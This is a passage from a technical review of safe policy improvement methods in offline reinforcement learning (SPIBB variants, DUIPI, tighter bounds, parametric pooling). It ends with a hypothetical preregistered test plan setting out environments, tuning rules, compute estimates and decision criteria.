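| Steps in dataset | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | Guaranteed minimum for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
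| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

None of the 10,000 runs broke a bound, although 99% confidence allows about 100 of them to do so. Scholl and colleagues suggest that the bounds may be too loose. The result is almost uninformative for the small datasets, because the methods had hardly changed the behaviour policy.

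Up to 100,000 steps, the worst runs were at most 1.4 points better than the behaviour policy, out of a possible 13.6. Adv-Soft-SPIBB improved this slowly because of its budget. At δ = 0.01, its Hoeffding error is about 4.5/√N. If two actions have 10,000 observations each, the method can move only 11% of the probability from one to the other. To switch completely, it needs about 810,000 observations of each. With the settings tuned for performance, ε = 1 and δ = 1, about 44 observations of each are enough for a complete switch.

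A user who wants a smaller possible loss loses more performance than one who wants higher confidence. Halving ε raised the guaranteed minimum to 25.5, but at a million steps it lowered performance in the worst runs from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and from 35.4 to 33.2 with the other inequality. Cutting δ to 0.001 lowered performance only to 31.9 and 34.9, respectively, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

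DUIPI did much better with 500,000 steps or more, and its guaranteed minimum was within half a point of its worst runs. This small gap makes the test more demanding, because even a small error in the bound could have led to violations. But DUIPI's bound has the weakest theoretical support of the three. It leaves out correlations between estimates, uses a linear approximation to track how errors spread, and assumes a prior and a normal distribution. The experiment is good evidence that these approximations work in Wet Chicken, but they could fail in another environment.

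An experimenter can measure how loose a bound is by multiplying its error term by a factor below 1 and lowering the factor until the failure rate reaches δ. If that happens at a factor of one tenth, the proof requires about 100 times as many observations as that environment needs, because the error shrinks as 1/√N. The smaller number of observations is enough only for the environments tested, so it doesn't replace the guarantee.

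### Fewer observations from a tighter proof

Wienhöft and colleagues reduced SPIBB's threshold by removing the factor 2^|S|. Their proof replaces an action that has many possible next states with a chain of yes-or-no steps. Suppose an action was tried ten times and led to state A five times, B three times and C twice. In the first step, the agent either reaches A, with an estimated probability of 5/10, or moves to a second step, where it reaches B with an estimated probability of 3/5 and otherwise reaches C. The estimated probability of reaching B is then 5/10 × 3/5 = 3/10, the same as before. The extra steps add no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its performance.

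Each step now has only two outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^|S| in the bound. The chains add states to the model, up to |S|²|A| in total, but this number appears inside the logarithm. The new threshold is

N = 32 · V² · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

The user doesn't have to build the chains, because they are used only in the proof. The algorithm stays the same except for its threshold.

A second version of the bound calculates the uncertainty about each yes-or-no step from a Beta distribution. It gives an even lower threshold, but its guarantee depends on the assumption of a uniform prior for each probability. The table gives the thresholds for Wet Chicken's settings and for larger environments with the same V, ζ, δ, γ and number of actions.

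| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-outcome bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.07 million | 1.18 million | 0.87 million |
| 100 | 6.34 million | 1.40 million | 1.08 million |
| 1,000 | 56.4 million | 1.77 million | 1.44 million |

The saving is large in big environments but modest in the small ones that researchers use for tests. Wienhöft and colleagues describe a tenfold reduction at around 100 states, but their formulas give only a 4.8-fold reduction at that size for the example they plot, and reach tenfold at about 250 states. No improvement to the logarithm can make the threshold practical, since the rest of the formula already comes to 80,000 in Wet Chicken.

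Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are still infeasible, so they worked backwards from a practical threshold for SPIBB. They computed the loss ζ that it allowed, then found the lower thresholds that gave the same ζ under the new bounds. On the 5 × 5 grid, the Beta version began to improve on the behaviour policy with datasets about half as large as SPIBB needed. Results on Wet Chicken and Resource Gathering were similar.

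This confirms that SPIBB improves sooner with a lower threshold, but it is weak evidence that the lower threshold is equally safe. For example, with a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.1, the original bound on the grid allows a loss of about 126, while the behaviour policy's performance is only 0.4. Two settings with the same guarantee can still have very different failure rates when the bound is this loose. The evidence of safety here comes mainly from the CVaR curves, which would be the same if someone had picked the lower thresholds by hand.

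### Fewer observations from known structure

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* instead increases the counts. Its method, parametric SPIBB, uses a description of the environment that shows which actions share the same unknown probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on a grid. It pools observations from those actions before estimating the probabilities and comparing the counts with the threshold.

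The study also removes actions that no optimal policy would take. For each action, it computes the return if every chance event went as well as possible. If this is lower than the return the agent could secure from the same state even if every chance event went as badly as possible, the action is useless whatever the probabilities. The check requires a map of the possible transitions but no data. A more exact version, which uses a solver for systems of equations and inequalities, was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair on the 25-square grid and another had not finished after twelve.

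The experiments used five environments and 1,024 repetitions, with a threshold of 200 set by hand. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing useless actions had no effect in three environments but reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 in the other two, a taxi task and Pac-Man.

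However, the worst runs fell below the behaviour policy in the taxi task, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, and fell further with pooling than without it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* attributes this to shared errors, since one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to perform at least as well as SPIBB. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the problem and kept the saving in data.

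The paper defends all these losses as within the allowed ζ. In rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41.36 at a threshold of 200. The agent gets 1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it, so returns lie between −20 and 20. The largest possible loss is therefore 40, which is below ζ.

At a threshold of 1,000, ζ was 19.09, which is probably too large to be useful. The opponent picks its favoured move 40% of the time and the others 30% each, so the best reply earns 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1. If this bias applies in every round, the best and worst policies differ by only about 4 points over the whole game. A study should therefore compare ζ with the gap between the behaviour policy and the worst policy. If ζ is larger, staying within the bound is not evidence of safety.

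Pooling could make a real guarantee achievable in a simulation. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, with V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the Beta bound requires about 12.5 million observations. Even if every move counted towards one pooled total, this would take up to 700,000 trajectories, compared with at most 10,000 in the original SPIBB experiment. By then, the estimated chance of moving in the chosen direction would have a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, which is far more precise than anyone needs to plan a route across 25 squares.

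### Whether an unproven method may be called safe

Researchers disagree about whether a heuristic inspired by a proof counts as a safe method. Those who say it does can point to good results. Nadjahi and colleagues found that the one-round versions of Soft-SPIBB, which have stronger theoretical support, were no safer in practice and fell short of the optimum on large datasets. They acknowledge that the neural network version has no guarantee, but report that it "allows safe policy improvement in practice". Relaxed SPIBB was also usually safer than the proven version. Scholl and colleagues found that Adv-Soft-SPIBB did slightly worse than the unproven version it came from.

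The objection is that safe policy improvement is by definition a probabilistic guarantee, and people want it because they can't test a policy before using it. A user with one dataset can't measure the failure rate, and the method may have done well in experiments because of some feature that the user's problem lacks. Relaxed SPIBB, for instance, no longer performed best when the data came from random actions.

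The objection to the word "safe" is correct, but it applies equally to SPIBB with a threshold of 7. A guarantee that allows a loss of 4,350 protects a user no better than no guarantee, so in both cases the evidence of safety comes from experiments. A report can reasonably recommend an unproven method on that evidence if it names the environments and doesn't use the wording of the proof. The table gives a suggested label for each version.

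| Version | Example | Suitable label | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, with settings computed from ζ and δ | SPIBB on Wet Chicken with a threshold of 2.07 million | Guaranteed | ζ, δ, and how often the method changed the policy |
| Proven, with settings chosen by hand | SPIBB with a threshold of 7 | Tuned, with no useful guarantee | The ζ that the setting implies, next to the largest possible loss |
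| Proven only under an assumption | Soft-SPIBB | Conditional | The share of state-action pairs where the assumption held |
| Unproven | Relaxed SPIBB | Heuristic, tested in the named environments | The failure rate and its upper confidence limit |

If a method has both a guaranteed and a tuned version, the experimenter should run both on the same datasets and report them in separate rows. The guaranteed version will often return the behaviour policy in every run, and without that row, readers could think the tuned version's improvement comes with a guarantee.

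## A complete test plan, worked through

The following study is hypothetical. Nobody has run it, so it has predictions but no results. It tests SPIBB on tables small enough for exact scoring, and the experimenter writes down this claim before the first run:

*In generated environments with 25 to 400 states, 1 to 25 observations of each relevant rare action, and behaviour policies from η = 0.1 to 0.9, SPIBB falls more than ζ = 0.02 below the behaviour policy in fewer than δ = 5% of runs; with five observations and η of 0.5 or 0.9, it also improves on that policy and beats the ordinary learner in the worst 5% of runs.*

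### The environments

The generator produces two families of environments, because a result from one kind of map may not hold on another. In both, γ is 0.95, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, reaching a trap gives −1, and either one ends the run. Each action has its intended result with a probability between 60% and 95%, which the generator draws separately for every state and action.

The grid family always uses a map of 5 × 5 blocks, with one goal block and one to three trap blocks. Each block contains 1, 4 or 16 squares, which gives 25, 100 or 400 states. A move takes the agent to a random square in the intended block or, if the move fails, in another neighbouring block. Adding states therefore doesn't make routes longer.

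In the random family, each action leads to one of four randomly chosen states. The shares of goals and traps are the same as on the grid.

The generator builds each behaviour policy from the optimal policy of a slightly inaccurate model. It makes 4% of the moves random, then changes the action in enough states to bring performance down to the target η. In the last of these states, it mixes the old and new actions to hit the target exactly. If the random moves alone push performance below the target, the generator draws a new environment, and the experimenter reports how often this happens.

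With four actions, the policy takes each action it doesn't prefer about 1% of the time, whatever its quality. Such a rare action is relevant if the optimal policy or the behaviour policy has at least a 1% chance of visiting its state. The experimenter sizes each dataset so that the median expected count of the relevant rare actions is 1, 5 or 25. Recorded trajectories start in random states so that even a weak policy visits the whole map, but scoring always starts from the same state.

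### The 27 conditions

Three sizes, three counts and three values of η make 27 conditions. The table gives the prediction for each combination of count and η. The prediction is the same for all three sizes because earlier results suggest that the number of states matters little once the counts are fixed.

| Behaviour policy | 1 observation | 5 observations | 25 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | SPIBB keeps a bad policy and loses on the mean | SPIBB loses on the mean | About equal |
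| η = 0.5 | SPIBB changes almost nothing | SPIBB wins in the worst runs | About equal |
| η = 0.9 | SPIBB changes almost nothing | SPIBB wins in the worst runs | About equal |

SPIBB should therefore win in only six of the 27 conditions. It should lose on the mean in six, do almost nothing in another six, and roughly tie in nine.

The other 21 conditions make it harder to pick a flattering setting after seeing the results. With two families and two measures, the full design allows 108 comparisons with the ordinary learner, and at the 5% significance level SPIBB could win about five of them by chance. An experimenter who had not named the six conditions in advance could present those wins as the cases where caution matters.

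Predicting where SPIBB will lose also tests the explanation for why caution helps. If SPIBB won easily with 25 observations of every relevant action, lucky observations would probably not be the reason, and the experimenter should check the ordinary learner's code for a mistake.

### The methods and their settings

The test compares SPIBB with the unchanged behaviour policy, imitation of the most frequent action, the ordinary learner, RaMDP and R-MIN. A planner that knows the true environment sets the upper end of the scale. Every learner gives unseen actions a value of −1, the lowest possible return. Before the test, SPIBB with a threshold of zero must return the same policies as the ordinary learner on 100 trial datasets.

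Four methods have a setting to tune, and each gets eight candidates:

| Method | Setting | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Count threshold N∧ | 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 |
| RaMDP | Penalty κ | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 |
| R-MIN | Count threshold | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 |
| Ordinary learner | Imaginary observations per action, from a uniform prior | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 |

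The tuning environments are separate from the test environments and come from a narrower range. They have only 25 or 100 states, and actions have their intended result 70% to 90% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends holding out whole scenarios as well as random seeds. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early example of this separation, used generated game levels to keep training and test sets distinct, and its agents overfitted to a surprising extent.

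For each safe method, the experimenter uses one setting in all 27 conditions. Among the settings that fail in fewer than 5% of runs in every tuning condition, the experimenter picks the one with the highest mean return. If none qualifies, the experimenter picks the setting with the lowest overall failure rate. The experimenter tests the ordinary learner twice, once with the setting chosen by this rule and once with the setting that has the highest mean return. On each measure, SPIBB has to beat the better of these two versions.

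Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage procedure, in which the experimenter first selects the settings and then compares the methods in fresh runs. They also advise checking whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range tested. If it does, the experimenter should extend the range and repeat the tuning before starting the test.

A version of SPIBB with a meaningful guarantee needs no runs. For 25 states, the two-outcome bound requires a threshold of

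32 · 1² · ln(8 · 25² · 4²/0.05) / (0.02² · 0.05²) ≈ 457 million

observations, so that version would return the behaviour policy every time. The study can therefore support only a claim about a tuned method in the environments it tests.

### Runs and computing time

For each size and family, the generator draws 2,000 environments. Each one gets three behaviour policies, three dataset sizes and two datasets of each size, or 18 datasets in total. This gives

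3 sizes × 2 families × 2,000 environments × 18 = 216,000 datasets,

or 4,000 per condition in each family. If the results of two datasets from the same environment have a correlation of 0.25, the 4,000 runs are worth 3,200 independent ones. SPIBB then passes the 5% floor test if its observed failure rate is below about 4.4%. A method with a true rate of 3% would almost always pass. One with a true rate of 4% would pass any single test about 86% of the time but would rarely pass in all conditions, so the test is strict.

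If the policy visits all states equally, one observation of each rare action takes about 100 visits per state. The datasets then range from 2,500 transitions (25 states, one observation) to a million (400 states, 25 observations). The table assumes that the simulator takes a million steps per second and that training and scoring one policy takes 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the size, averaging 0.187 seconds. A short pilot on tuning environments should check these times.

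| Part of the study | Calculation | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the test data | 39 billion steps | 10.9 |
| Training and scoring on the test data | 216,000 datasets × 33 policies × 0.187 s | 370 |
| Tuning | 14,400 datasets × 32 policies × 0.03 s, plus recording | 4.1 |
| Experiment with priors | 88,000 policies × 0.05 s | 1.2 |
| Total | | About 386 |

The 33 policies come from four methods with eight settings each, plus imitation. Running every setting on the test data lets the experimenter see afterwards what perfect tuning would have achieved. The whole study takes about 12 hours on a 32-core machine. A limit of 800 core-hours leaves room for errors in the assumed times. That limit is a third of the 2,400 core-hours that Laroche and colleagues used for their experiments on small environments.

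A study with neural networks on this scale would take much more computing time. In the helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor for a single run with 10,000 transitions. At that speed, 4,000 runs of one method in one condition would take about 4,000 hours on one processor.

### A smaller experiment with priors

The experiment for Bayesian methods reuses 4,000 datasets from the grid family, with 100 states, five observations and η = 0.5.

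Actions go astray between 5% and 40% of the time, with an average of 22.5%. Six of the priors combine an assumed average of 2%, 22.5% or 60% with a strength of 5 or 50 imaginary observations. After five real observations, the weaker priors still have half the weight and the stronger ones have 91%. A seventh prior excludes every rate above 10%.

Three methods use each prior: the ordinary learner, DUIPI, and a version of SPIBB that plans with the prior but counts only real observations towards its threshold. A fourth method, the ordinary learner without a prior, runs once per dataset. All four are given the possible results of each action, so they only have to learn how often an action has an unintended result. With seven priors and 4,000 datasets, this produces 3 × 7 × 4,000 + 4,000 = 88,000 policies. DUIPI's ξ and SPIBB's threshold are chosen on tuning environments with the accurate prior,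 then kept the same for every prior.

The strong prior that assumes 2% should be the most dangerous, because it makes routes beside traps look safe. For each method, the experimenter reports which priors raise the failure rate above 5%. These results don't affect the verdict on the main claim.

### The decision rule

The study supports the claim only if SPIBB passes all three tests in both families:

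1. In all 27 conditions, its failure rate is below 5%.
2. In the six named conditions, its mean return covers at least 10% of the distance from the behaviour policy to the optimum.
3. In the same six conditions, its 5% CVaR is more than 0.02 above the ordinary learner's.

The CVaR here is the average change in return, relative to the behaviour policy, over the worst 5% of runs, in unnormalised units. Each result must pass with one-sided 95% confidence, which the experimenter calculates by resampling whole environments. The experimenter doesn't correct for multiple tests because SPIBB has to pass every one.

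The third test is the least precise, because it uses only the worst 200 runs in each family. If the ordinary learner's losses in those runs exceed the cut-off by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of its CVaR is about 0.015. SPIBB would then need an observed advantage of about 0.045 to pass.

In the outcome table, the method wins on the mean if its mean return is higher than the ordinary learner's, again with 95% confidence, in all six conditions and both families. The claim doesn't require a win on the mean.

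### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, design and analysis before running the experiments, then reporting any departures from it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials. For this study, the plan would contain the claim, the table of predictions, the generator's code, the tuning rule, the decision rule and the analysis program.

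*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have to vary the design of an experiment that is cheap to run. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, state the main outcome and decision rule in advance, and keep planned analyses separate from exploratory ones.

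Her proposal concerns behavioural experiments on AI agents. She considers ordinary machine learning benchmarks less vulnerable because their test sets and measures are fixed. But in a study like this one, the experimenter writes the environment generator and can change the test set as easily as the method, so the problem is much the same.

A few reinforcement learning studies have used preregistration. At a 2020 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reviewers judged proposals before the experiments took place. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists two papers with reinforcement learning in the title. *Playing Atari with Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2021) reports that models combining neural networks with quantum circuits achieved no meaningful results on Breakout and Pong. *Context-Adaptive Reinforcement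 Learning using Unsupervised Learning of Context Variables* (Eghbal-zadeh, Henkel and Widmer, 2021) is about agents that must adapt to changing circumstances. At the 2021 workshop, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022) proposed a study of control tasks where the environment keeps changing while the agent computes its action.

None of these studies is about safe policy improvement. Acceptance of a plan also doesn't ensure that its results will be published. The organisers accepted *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020) for the 2020 workshop, with results due in the proceedings, but the published volume has no paper of that title. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues didn't require preregistration and argues that they should, while acknowledging that it can cause stress and lengthen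 projects.

Preregistration is weaker protection for simulation studies than for clinical trials, because a dishonest experimenter could run the whole study overnight, see the results and register the plan the next morning. Rerunning with new random seeds wouldn't expose this, since 4,000 runs give nearly the same averages with any seeds. A second team would provide better protection by adding its own family of environments after registration and running the frozen methods on it.

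### What each outcome would support

The experimenter checks the floor first, then whether SPIBB changed the policy, and only then the comparisons. More than one row of the table can apply. Any pattern outside the plan's predictions is exploratory, and testing it requires a new registered study with new environments.

| Outcome | What it supports | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB fails the floor test in any condition | The claim is false as stated, even if SPIBB beats every other method | Draw several hundred new datasets in the environments where both runs failed, to find the cause |
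| SPIBB wins in the worst runs only | Caution protects against bad policies but doesn't raise the average | Increase the loss from traps in steps, to find where SPIBB also wins on the mean |
| SPIBB wins in both measures | In these conditions, SPIBB is the better choice even for a user who cares only about the average | Replace the tables with small networks in the grid family, using coordinates as input |
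| SPIBB is safe but never changes the policy | Keeping the behaviour policy is safe, which was already known | Test counts of 8, 12 and 18, to find where SPIBB starts to improve |
| SPIBB beats the ordinary learner but not RaMDP or R-MIN | Caution helps, but falling back on the behaviour policy adds nothing to a simple penalty | Test all three with their settings unchanged in a new family, to see whether the penalty is more fragile |
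| SPIBB wins only with settings tuned on the test environments | The mechanism can work, but the tuning rule doesn't find the right setting | Develop a rule that chooses the threshold from the dataset alone, and test it on new environments |
| SPIBB wins in only one family | The claim holds for that family, and some feature of its maps matters | Redirect a growing share of the grid's moves to random squares, to find where the advantage appears or disappears |
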